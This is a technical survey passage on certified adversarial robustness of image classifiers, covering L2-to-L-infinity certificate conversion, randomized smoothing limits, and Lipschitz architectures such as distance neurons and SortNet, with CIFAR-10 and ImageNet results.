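The 0.8 comes from the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. With d such weights, the L1 norm is about 0.798d and the L2 norm about √d. The conversion factor is therefore close to √d even when the weights are unequal, as long as most pixels have some influence. Even if only one pixel value in a hundred matters, the factor can still be a tenth of √d, or 5.5 on CIFAR-10.

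A ReLU network is linear within each region of a partition of the input space. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses the same ratio of margin to dual norm for the distance to a decision boundary inside such a region. The gradient changes from region to region, so the ratio at x alone doesn't certify anything outside the region that contains x. A Lipschitz constant for L-infinity perturbations must be at least the largest L1 norm of the gradient anywhere in the input space. If the gradient reaches its largest L2 norm at an input where its entries have equal magnitude across all d pixels, the global L-infinity constant is √d times the L2 constant.

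### Bounding the L1 norm directly

One can get an L-infinity radius without conversion by bounding the L1 norm of the gradient of each logit difference and dividing the margin by that bound. If the bound is exact, this radius is at least as large as the converted one, because ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d × ‖w‖₂ for any gradient w, but a looser computed bound can give a smaller radius.

When a layer measures both its inputs and its outputs in L-infinity, its Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. A rotation of the plane by 45 degrees has rows of (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), so its constant is 1.41. Two such rotations in a row have a product bound of 2. Together they rotate the plane by 90 degrees, which only swaps the coordinates and reverses one sign, so the true constant is 1. The product of the spectral norms is also 1, and multiplying it by √2 gives 1.41. Here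 the conversion beats the layer-by-layer L-infinity bound. (Networks built for L-infinity use different layers, whose constants multiply without this loss.)

A compromise is to change norms only once, at the first layer. Let A be its weight matrix, and define

‖A‖_{∞→2} = the largest value of ‖Aδ‖₂ for ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 1.

Let A be the first layer's weight matrix. Multiplying ‖A‖_{∞→2} by an L2 constant for the rest of the network gives a constant for L-infinity perturbations. It is never larger than the constant converted from L2 using √d, because ‖Aδ‖₂ ≤ ‖A‖₂ × √d × ‖δ‖∞. Suppose A leaves one of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values unchanged and multiplies the others by 0.1. Its spectral norm is 1, so the conversion multiplies the constant for the rest of the network by √3,072 = 55.4. Using ‖A‖_{∞→2} = √(1 + 3,071 × 0.01) = 5.6 instead makes the certified radius almost ten times as large.

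Using the first layer's ‖A‖_{∞→2} does not improve on the generic √d factor if that layer is orthogonal, as it is in many of the best L2 networks. An orthogonal matrix preserves the L2 length of every perturbation, and the longest perturbations in the unit L-infinity ball have length √d, so ‖A‖_{∞→2} is exactly √d.

### Projecting the input onto fewer dimensions

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, use this norm for classifiers that first project the image onto a subspace. Let Π be the matrix of an orthogonal projection onto k dimensions. The classifier depends only on Πx, and projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so the perturbations δ and Πδ have the same effect. If the classifier has an L2 radius r at x, the label is safe whenever ‖Πδ‖₂ < r, which gives the L-infinity radius

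r / ‖Π‖_{∞→2}.

The divisor lies between √k and √d. The upper bound holds because every vector s with entries ±1 has length √d, and a projection never lengthens a vector. The lower bound holds because the average of ‖Πs‖₂² over all such s is k, so ‖Πs‖₂ is at least √k for at least one s.

Awasthi and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images lose little when each color channel is reduced from 1,024 dimensions to 200. For all three channels together, k is 600 and the divisor lies between 24.5 and 55.4, so the L-infinity radius could be up to 2.3 times the one from the ordinary conversion.

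The divisor's place in this range depends on the subspace. If the projection keeps only k of the pixels, the divisor is √k. If the subspace contains the uniform image, in which every pixel has the same value, the divisor is √d however small k is, because brightening every pixel by 1 is a perturbation of L-infinity size 1 and L2 length √d, and the projection leaves it unchanged. Natural images differ a lot in overall brightness, so a projection that preserves them well will usually preserve most of this uniform direction too. A low rank alone may therefore reduce the divisor very little for L-infinity perturbations.

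Awasthi and colleagues demonstrate their L-infinity gains in the discrete cosine transform basis, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns instead of pixels. Uniform brightness is a single coordinate in this basis, and they find projections that keep most of the image and have a small divisor. The resulting certificates limit the change in each wave coefficient, so they aren't directly comparable to certificates for a change of 8/255 in each pixel.

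The divisor ‖Π‖_{∞→2} equals the largest L1 norm of any vector in the subspace with L2 norm 1. If a classifier depends on x only through Πx, its gradient w lies in the subspace, so the divisor is the largest value that the gradient ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ can take for any such classifier.

The projection has to be part of the classifier. If the images merely lie near a subspace, an attacker can still perturb them in directions outside it, and an ordinary network's output may change a lot as a result.

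Computing ‖Π‖_{∞→2} exactly is NP-hard. Searching for the worst perturbation would give a lower bound on the norm, which could make the certificate false, so Awasthi and colleagues compute an upper bound from a relaxed optimization problem. This bound is at most π/2 times the true squared norm, so its square root is at most about 1.25 times the true norm. A general-purpose solver is slow even for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, so they developed a faster approximate algorithm that always returns a valid upper bound. It also works for ‖A‖_{∞→2} with any first-layer matrix A.

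The projection also helps randomized smoothing in L2. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ typically has length σ√d in the full space but only σ√k in the subspace, so the network may tolerate up to √(d/k) times as much noise per direction. At an L2 radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, Awasthi and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of about 35% with an ordinary accuracy of about 65%. At the same certified accuracy, the earlier method of Salman and colleagues had an ordinary accuracy of about 50%. This gain does carry over to pixel-by-pixel L-infinity certificates, because it enlarges the L2 radius before the conversion.

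### Combining L1 and L-infinity certificates

An L-infinity certificate alone gives a small L2 radius because it doesn't cover single-pixel changes larger than its own radius, which an L1 certificate with a larger radius can cover. Croce and Hein show that, for a linear classifier, having both certificates gives a much larger L2 radius than either gives alone.

Let ε₁ and ε∞ be the certified radii in L1 and L-infinity, m the margin over one rival class, and w the gradient of the logit difference.

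1. The L1 certificate implies that ‖w‖∞ ≤ m/ε₁, and the L-infinity certificate implies that ‖w‖₁ ≤ m/ε∞.
2. Replacing one factor in each square w_i² by the largest absolute weight gives ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖∞ × ‖w‖₁ ≤ m²/(ε₁ε∞).
3. The L2 radius, m/‖w‖₂, is therefore at least √(ε₁ε∞).

Croce and Hein derive a slightly larger radius geometrically. The set of inputs that a linear classifier assigns to one class is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If it contains the L1 ball and the L-infinity ball around x, it also contains their convex hull, the smallest convex set around both. When ε₁ lies between ε∞ and d × ε∞, the largest L2 ball inside this hull has radius

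ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. If the ratio is a whole number, α is zero and the radius is exactly √(ε₁ε∞). For MNIST they take ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1. The ratio is 10 and the L2 radius is 1/√10 = 0.316. With ε₁ = 1.05, α would be 0.5 and the radius 0.328, compared with a geometric mean of 0.324.

The result doesn't depend on the number of pixels. For a classifier about which nothing is known except that its label is constant in both balls, the hull argument fails, and the L2 radius is the distance to the nearest point outside both:

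√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)).

At that point one coordinate equals ε∞ and the rest of the L1 budget is spread evenly over the others. The table compares the three ways to get an L2 radius.

| Certified radii | Better of the two separate conversions | Both balls, any classifier | Convex hull, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: L1 of 1, L-infinity of 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| CIFAR-10: L1 of 2, L-infinity of 2/255 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.125 |

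Croce and Hein apply the hull formula to a ReLU network only where the linear region around x contains both the L1 and L-infinity balls. Ordinary training often leaves these regions small, so they add a training penalty that pushes the region boundaries and the decision boundaries away from the training images in both norms.

The resulting network had an ordinary accuracy of 53.0% on the CIFAR-10 test set. It classified 35.4% of the first 1,000 test images correctly with certificates in all three norms at once, for radii of 2 in L1, 0.1 in L2 and 2/255 in L-infinity. None of the ten other networks in the comparison exceeded 2%, although several were trained for provable robustness in L2 or L-infinity. The certified percentages come from separate verification programs, not the hull formula, so they test the training penalty more than the formula.

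For Lipschitz certificates, the argument doesn't need linear regions. Let A₁ and A∞ be the largest L-infinity and L1 norms, respectively, of the gradient of a logit difference over all inputs. By step 2, the gradient's L2 norm never exceeds √(A₁ × A∞), so this is a valid L2 Lipschitz constant even for a nonlinear network. Dividing the margin by it gives a certified L2 radius of at least √(ε₁ε∞). This result is stronger than the union formula's because a Lipschitz certificate limits the gradient everywhere, while the union formula assumes only that the label is constant in two balls.

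None of this enlarges an L-infinity radius derived from an L2 certificate. The corners of the cube, where every coordinate changes by the same magnitude, limit that radius. An L1 ball extends furthest along the axes, so adding it to the hull doesn't extend the hull further toward those corners unless the L1 ball contains the whole L2 ball.

### Randomized smoothing under L-infinity

The standard smoothing certificate, which depends on vote shares under Gaussian noise, is an L2 certificate. Laplace noise gives L1 certificates, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. Several papers from 2020 show that for L-infinity, changing the noise can't remove the dependence on √d.

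Blum and colleagues consider noise η drawn from any distribution. They call the noise suitable for a radius ε and a gap τ if it gives the following guarantee for every base classifier: wherever the top class leads the second by more than τ in the vote shares, the label stays the same within L-infinity distance ε. They prove that the average squared length of the noise must then be at least

ε² × d² × (1 − τ) / (800 × τ²).

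For an L-infinity radius of ε on an image with d pixels, the noise variance per pixel has to grow in proportion to ε² × d, so the standard deviation grows like ε × √d. At least 99% of the pixels need noise of this order, so it can't be concentrated in a few unimportant places. For an L2 radius, the necessary noise per pixel doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

The proof has four steps.

1. If the guarantee holds for every base classifier, the noisy copies of x and of x + v must be hard to tell apart for every allowed perturbation v. Otherwise one could build a base classifier that detects the shift and changes the smoothed label.
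2. To hide a shift by v, the noise must vary enough in the direction of v. Its mean squared component in that direction has to be at least ‖v‖₂² × (1 − τ)/(200τ²).
3. The corners of the L-infinity ball, where every coordinate is ε or −ε, are shifts of length ε√d. If d is a power of two, d of these corners are perpendicular to one another, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are in two dimensions. For other values of d, the same construction on part of the coordinates gives more than d/2 perpendicular shifts of nearly the same length.
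4. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of the noise is at least the sum of its squared components in these directions. There are on the order of d directions, and each needs a squared component on the order of ε²d, so the total is on the order of ε²d².

They conclude that certifying in L2 with Gaussian noise and dividing the radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do, in terms of how the noise grows with d. The constant 1/800 is small, and they did not try to optimize it. For an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a gap of 0.5, the theorem requires an average standard deviation of only 0.09, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise needs about 2.6 in the worst case. The proof therefore does not rule out a distribution that is better by a constant factor at that image size, but it does rule out one whose advantage keeps growing with the number of pixels.

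*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), reaches a similar conclusion with a different definition of robustness. It measures noise by the expected size of its largest coordinate, and its lower bound on that size also grows like √d. Gaussian noise exceeds the bound by a factor that grows only like √(log d), which is 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for ImageNet, ignoring constant factors.

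They also tried noise whose density depends on its L-infinity norm. The largest coordinate of this noise has to grow in proportion to d, much faster than for Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise gave certified accuracies of 40% to 60% at an L-infinity radius of 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0011 on ImageNet, or 1.5/255 and 0.28/255. The L-infinity noise reached the same accuracies only at 0.00015 and 0.000007. These radii come from an older formula. The later formula by Cohen and colleagues gives larger radii for Gaussian noise.

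*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) studies smoothing with noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel. For a wide class of these distributions, the largest certifiable radius in a p-norm with p > 2 shrinks with the input dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for L-infinity. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.

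These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every base classifier. A certificate can do better by using more information, such as the fact that the classifier ignores everything outside a subspace. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the input dimension as a way around their result.

### Converted accuracies in practice

At small radii on small images, the conversion worked well even though it shrinks the certified radius. Blum and colleagues trained a smoothed network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12. It had an ordinary accuracy of 78.8% and certified 62.6% of the test images at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. The earlier smoothed network of Salman and colleagues certified 60.8%, and five methods that don't use smoothing certified between 45.9% and 54.0%.

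Current 1-Lipschitz networks come close to this without sampling. The largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at an L2 radius of 108/255, which converts to an L-infinity radius of 1.95/255.

Larger radii quickly require too much noise. The next table gives the standard deviation that Gaussian smoothing needs on CIFAR-10 for each radius. One column is for a top class that gets all of 100,000 votes, at the usual confidence level, and the other is for a top class with a vote share of exactly 90%. Both columns are calculated as if the remaining votes all went to one other class.

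| L-infinity radius | L2 radius needed | σ with a unanimous vote | σ with a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 1.36 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.91 | 2.71 |

With that number of votes, a network smoothed at σ = 0.12 can't certify a radius above about 2.1/255 for any image. Certifying a radius of 16/255 at a 90% vote share would require a σ almost three times the whole range of pixel values.

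Awasthi and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of about 35% at an L2 radius of 1.0, which converts to an L-infinity radius of 4.6/255. The same network's certified accuracy can't be higher at the larger radius of 8/255. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) certified 40.06% of the test images at 8/255 with a network built for L-infinity. They consider smoothing unsuitable for L-infinity except at very small radii, where they acknowledge that their own networks have a lot of room for improvement.

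On ImageNet, an L2 certificate must have a radius of 3.04 to guarantee an L-infinity radius of even 2/255. Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of images at an L2 radius of 3. They certified 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, which corresponds to an L-infinity radius of only 0.33/255.

The L-infinity radius can stay the same at higher resolution, however, if the network tolerates more noise per pixel. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and raised the noise level σ in proportion to √d, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The certified accuracy at each L-infinity radius stayed about the same, so the network tolerated twice as much noise per pixel at 64 pixels per side as at 32. Enlarging an image mostly repeats information, which lets a network average out noise over neighboring pixels. Photographs taken at a higher resolution also contain new detail, which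 noise can hide, so they may not allow the same increase in σ.

The conversion is still a standard reference point for smoothing. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits it with state-of-the-art L-infinity robustness, but cites a 2020 result that predates the 40.06% at 8/255.

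## Certifying L-infinity perturbations directly

Converting an L2 certificate to L-infinity divides the radius by √d. Measuring the inputs and outputs of every layer in L-infinity avoids this conversion. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants then bounds how much an L-infinity perturbation can change the logits.

### Row sums

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant in L-infinity is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. Computing it takes only additions, so it avoids the underestimates that power iteration can produce. ReLU and max-pooling have constant 1, as in L2.

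If every row sum in a network is at most 1, each logit is 1-Lipschitz. The gap between two logits can then shrink at a rate of at most 2, so the certified radius is margin/2. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, point out that the Lipschitz constant alone can't prove a larger radius. If the last layer is linear, we can replace the 2 with the L1 distance between the two logits' weight rows. For the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), that distance is 1, which doubles the radius.

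The product of row sums is often much too large. Suppose that a two-layer network has the logit difference

s(x) = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + ReLU(x_1 − x_2).

The rows of the first layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each has an absolute row sum of 2. The second layer adds the two results, so its absolute row sum is also 2 and the product is 4. At x = (0.5, 0), the margin is 1, and dividing it by the product gives a certified radius of 0.25. The true distance is 0.5, because the closest input where s reaches zero is (0, 0).

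The product is too large because no perturbation can change both hidden values at their maximum rate. The value x_1 + x_2 changes fastest when the inputs move in the same direction, and x_1 − x_2 when they move in opposite directions. For any step (δ_1, δ_2), |δ_1 + δ_2| and |δ_1 − δ_2| add up to twice the larger of |δ_1| and |δ_2|, so the true constant is 2. As with the two rotations in the previous section, converting from L2 gives a tighter bound than using the row sums. Both layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the L2 constant is at most 2. Multiplying by √d = √2 gives a bound of 2.83 on the L-infinity constant and a radius of 0.35.

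The gap between the row-sum bound and the converted L2 bound can grow with the width of the network. Suppose a layer has n hidden units whose weight rows are mutually perpendicular, with n entries of 1 or −1 each, and the second layer adds the units' outputs. The product of row sums is then n², while the converted L2 constant is n√n. With 1,024 units, the row sums give a radius 32 times smaller than the conversion.

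### What bounded row sums can't certify

Training can keep every row sum at or below 1, which keeps the product at or below 1. But a unit that depends equally on d inputs can then give each one a weight of at most 1/d, so changing one input barely affects the unit when d is large.

Zhang and colleagues (2022) develop this into a theorem about Boolean functions, which assign 0 or 1 to each list of d zeros and ones. The theorem covers standard Lipschitz networks, whose linear layers have row sums of at most 1 and whose activation functions are 1-Lipschitz and act on each value separately. It applies to every non-constant Boolean function that is symmetric, meaning that its value depends only on the number of ones. OR, AND and majority are examples. For each such function, there is a set of correctly labeled lists on which no standard Lipschitz network, however deep or wide, can certify every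 list at a radius above 1/(2d).

Any two different lists of zeros and ones are exactly 1 apart in L-infinity distance, so a nearest-neighbor classifier can certify a radius of 1/2 on all of them. The limit on this radius is 0.0006 for a standard Lipschitz network with 784 inputs. This limit has a short proof for the OR function, which is 1 if at least one input is 1.

1. Take the list of all zeros, labeled 0, and the d lists that contain a single one, labeled 1. Pair each of these d lists with the list of all zeros.
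2. Between the two lists of pair i, a first-layer unit with weights w changes by at most |w_i|. Over all d pairs, its changes add up to at most its row sum, which is at most 1.
3. A unit in the next layer changes by at most a weighted sum of the changes in the units below it, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1. Its own changes over the d pairs therefore also add up to at most 1, and the same holds for every later layer, up to the logits.
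4. The changes in the two logits together add up to at most 2 over the d pairs, so in at least one pair they come to 2/d or less.
5. The two lists in that pair have different labels, so the difference between the logits must change sign. The two margins add up to at most 2/d, the smaller one is at most 1/d, and its certified radius is at most 1/(2d).

The theorem limits the radius we can certify from row sums, but a network's true radius can be larger. For example, an ordinary ReLU network can compute the largest of its inputs exactly and use it to decide OR with a true radius of 1/2. Dividing each layer's weights by its largest row sum, and scaling the biases to match, turns any ReLU network into a standard Lipschitz network with the same labels. The theorem therefore applies to the OR network too, and the product of its row sums can't certify a radius above 1/(2d) on these lists.

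The theorem does not establish how well tighter bounds would work on ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues expect that such bounds could avoid the limit but would take more computation. Their result does not apply to L2. It also does not set a limit for photographs, since it only proves that a bad dataset exists for each d. MNIST comes closest to the theorem's conditions, because most of its pixels are nearly black or white.

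The maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 is a 1-Lipschitz function, but every standard Lipschitz network approximates it with an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some input. The constant function 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2, so for large d these networks can do little better than a constant in the worst case. The bound holds for any elementwise activation function, so replacing the ReLU with the absolute value doesn't help.

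### Sorting activations

Sorting a layer's values gives the maximum directly and has an L-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1. If no value moves by more than ε, at least k values are still at or above the old k-th largest value minus ε, so the k-th largest value can't fall by more than ε. By the same argument in reverse, it can't rise by more than ε.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) that networks that sort their values in pairs and have row sums of 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. For inputs measured in another norm, only the first layer changes, and its rows must have a dual norm of 1. The proof uses a lemma, restated by Brau and colleagues, about a family of 1-Lipschitz functions that meets two conditions. The family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. It must also contain a function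 that takes any two given values at any two given inputs, as long as the values differ by no more than the distance between the inputs. Combining enough of these functions through maxima and minima then approximates the target everywhere in a bounded region.

The restriction to a single output matters little for L-infinity certificates, because a logit vector is 1-Lipschitz in L-infinity whenever each of its logits is. One can therefore approximate each logit with its own network and run the networks side by side. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on differential equations, approximates functions with several outputs one component at a time. If one measures the outputs in L2 instead, the Lipschitz constant can be larger by a factor of up to the square root of the number of outputs.

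The theorem puts no limit on the number of sorting operations. According to *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019), nobody had proved such a result for networks of fixed depth. The 2022 paper shows that no fixed depth is enough when the networks sort in pairs. A layer can only compare values two at a time, as in a knockout tournament, so approximating the maximum of d inputs takes more than log₂ d layers. Some Boolean functions require a depth proportional to d. With 784 inputs, a four-layer network has an error of at least 0.495 at some point when approximating the maximum.

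Earlier experiments used at most four layers because deeper networks of this kind are hard to train. On MNIST, such a network had a certified accuracy of 79.0% at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 but only 2.0% at 0.3.

### Neurons that measure a distance

Zhang, Cai and colleagues replaced the weighted sum altogether in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021). Their neuron computes

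u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the L-infinity distance from its input to a learned point w, plus a learned number b. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some distance changes its distance from w by at most the same amount, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz for every choice of w and b. For example, if w = (0.2, 0.9) and x = (0.5, 0.5), the coordinates differ by 0.3 and 0.4, and the distance is 0.4. If each coordinate of x moves by at most 0.1, the distance stays between 0.3 and 0.5.

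A network of these neurons is 1-Lipschitz in L-infinity, so its certified radius is again margin/2. A single neuron can also compute the maximum of its inputs. If the inputs are between 0 and 1, setting w = (−1, …, −1) and b = −1 gives max(x_i + 1) − 1 = max x_i. Two layers can represent any Boolean function exactly.

Two layers can also certify a whole dataset. Suppose that any two inputs with different labels are more than 2r apart. Zhang and colleagues, in their follow-up paper on training these networks, give the first layer one neuron for each input in the dataset, with w equal to that input. The second layer then computes, for each class j,

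f_j(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest input of class j).

For an input from the dataset, the correct logit is 0 and every other logit is below −2r, so the certified radius exceeds r. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual test radius of 8/255. This network memorizes its dataset, as Leino and colleagues' nearest-neighbor construction does in L2.

More recently, *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) used these neurons to certify classifiers that work with topological summaries of the data.

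### Why distance networks are hard to train

The output of a distance neuron depends only on the coordinate where x and w differ most. A neuron with 5,120 inputs therefore gets a gradient for just one of its 5,120 weights from each training example. To spread the gradient across more weights, the 2021 papers replace the L-infinity distance with a p-norm distance during training. They start at p = 8, increase p gradually to 1,000, and then switch to the L-infinity distance.

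When p is finite, the network is no longer 1-Lipschitz. A neuron with d inputs has an L-infinity Lipschitz constant of d^(1/p), and these constants multiply from layer to layer. For the six-layer network used on CIFAR-10, the product is about 568 at p = 8 and about 1.05 at p = 1,000.

The original training used the hinge loss, which stops pushing once a margin reaches a threshold. Early in training, when the Lipschitz constant may be in the hundreds, an image can reach the threshold while still very close to the decision boundary. The margins then collapse as p rises, and by then the gradients are too sparse to restore them. A margin of 16/255 is enough for a radius of 8/255, but the original experiments used a threshold of 80/255, and lower thresholds gave worse results even on the training images. At the end of training, only 1.62% of the training images had margins above the threshold.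 For the rest, the hinge loss was linear, so training in effect maximized the average margin regardless of the radius.

The follow-up paper keeps the changing p but replaces the loss with a mix of cross-entropy and a hinge loss that acts only on correctly classified images. Cross-entropy dominates at first because it widens margins without a fixed threshold, and its weight then shrinks toward zero. On the same architecture, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.3% to 40.1% at a radius of 8/255 and from 19.3% to 29.0% at 16/255.

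### SortNet

SortNet, the network the 2022 paper proposes, uses all of the differences |x_i − w_i|, while a distance neuron uses only the largest. Each SortNet neuron adds a bias to every input, applies an activation function, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Each step is 1-Lipschitz in L-infinity. The neuron is a distance neuron if the activation is the absolute value and all the weight is on the largest value. Other choices reproduce the networks of Anil and colleagues.

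Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training slow. To avoid this, the practical version fixes the weights at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. During training, each neuron drops each input independently with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. The k-th largest value is the maximum exactly when the neuron keeps it and drops the k − 1 larger ones, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), so the average output equals the intended weighted sum.

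With ρ = 0.3 and the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, that sum is 0.63 + 0.105 + 0.013 = 0.75. After training, the network sorts exactly but keeps only the ten largest values. Dropping the others doesn't affect the certificate, because the remaining weights still add up to at most 1.

With the same training method, ρ = 0.3 often gave a certified accuracy more than five points higher than ρ = 0, which is the distance network. But against the distance network with its own improved training, the advantage at 8/255 disappears. The median certified accuracy over eight runs is 40.08% for SortNet and 40.06% for the distance network. (SortNet's published 40.39% is its best run.)

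Because ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂, each SortNet logit is also 1-Lipschitz in L2. A different group, Zhang and colleagues, used this in 2026 to detect attacks instead of resisting them. An attack of limited size can't push an input far past the decision boundary, so rejecting every input with a small margin catches all successful attacks within the chosen L2 radius. This also rejects some unaltered images.

### Certified accuracy in L-infinity

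The table gives certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. The SortNet and distance-network figures are medians of eight runs. The last row gives results for networks trained with interval or linear bounds, a different family of certificates. Its figures for 2/255 and 8/255 come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), which retuned and compared many such methods. Its figure for 16/255 dates from 2021.

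| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network | 54.1 (60.6) | 40.1 (54.3) | 29.0 (48.5) |
| SortNet | 56.2 (65.8) | 40.1 (54.5) | – |
| Randomized smoothing, converted from L2 | 62.6 (78.8) | 25.2 (52.3) | – |
| Interval or linear bounds | 64.4 (78.8) | 35.4 (54.3) | 24.5 (36.7) |

At 2/255, the L-infinity Lipschitz networks have the lowest certified accuracy of the three families. At 8/255, they lead interval and linear bounds by about 5 points and converted smoothing by about 15 points. The gap to smoothing is far larger on MNIST, where SortNet certifies 98.1% of the test images at a radius of 0.1 and converted smoothing certifies about 12%.

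The distance network is weak at small radii such as 2/255 because its ordinary accuracy is low, not because the certificate is loose. At 2/255, a gradient-based attack left 54.3% of the test images correctly classified, only 0.2 points more than the certified accuracy. The gap is 1.8 points at 8/255 and 3.7 at 16/255, so a better proof could add very little for these networks. They are fully connected, without the convolutions that help other networks with images, and Zhang and colleagues name a better architecture as an important next step.

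Certification is also fast. A distance network certifies all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in less than 2 seconds and SortNet does so in 8 seconds, while Mao and colleagues allow their verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image.

On larger images, published results cover only a radius of 1/255, and the best Lipschitz results come from hybrids that use SortNet to extract features and a small ordinary network to classify them. Interval bounds certify the ordinary network. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger hybrid has a median certified accuracy of 17.6% and an accuracy of 25.4% on unperturbed images. A distance network alone reached 11.0% certified accuracy, and the best method in *CTBENCH* reached 27.7%.

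Converting an L2 radius does about as well as the hybrid here. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has an ordinary accuracy of 45.5% on Tiny-ImageNet and certifies 18.0% of the test images at an L2 radius of 108/255, which converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.97/255. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the larger hybrid has an ordinary accuracy of 14.8% and certifies 9.4% of the images at an L-infinity radius of 1/255. An earlier method based on linear bounds certifies 8.7% at the same radius.
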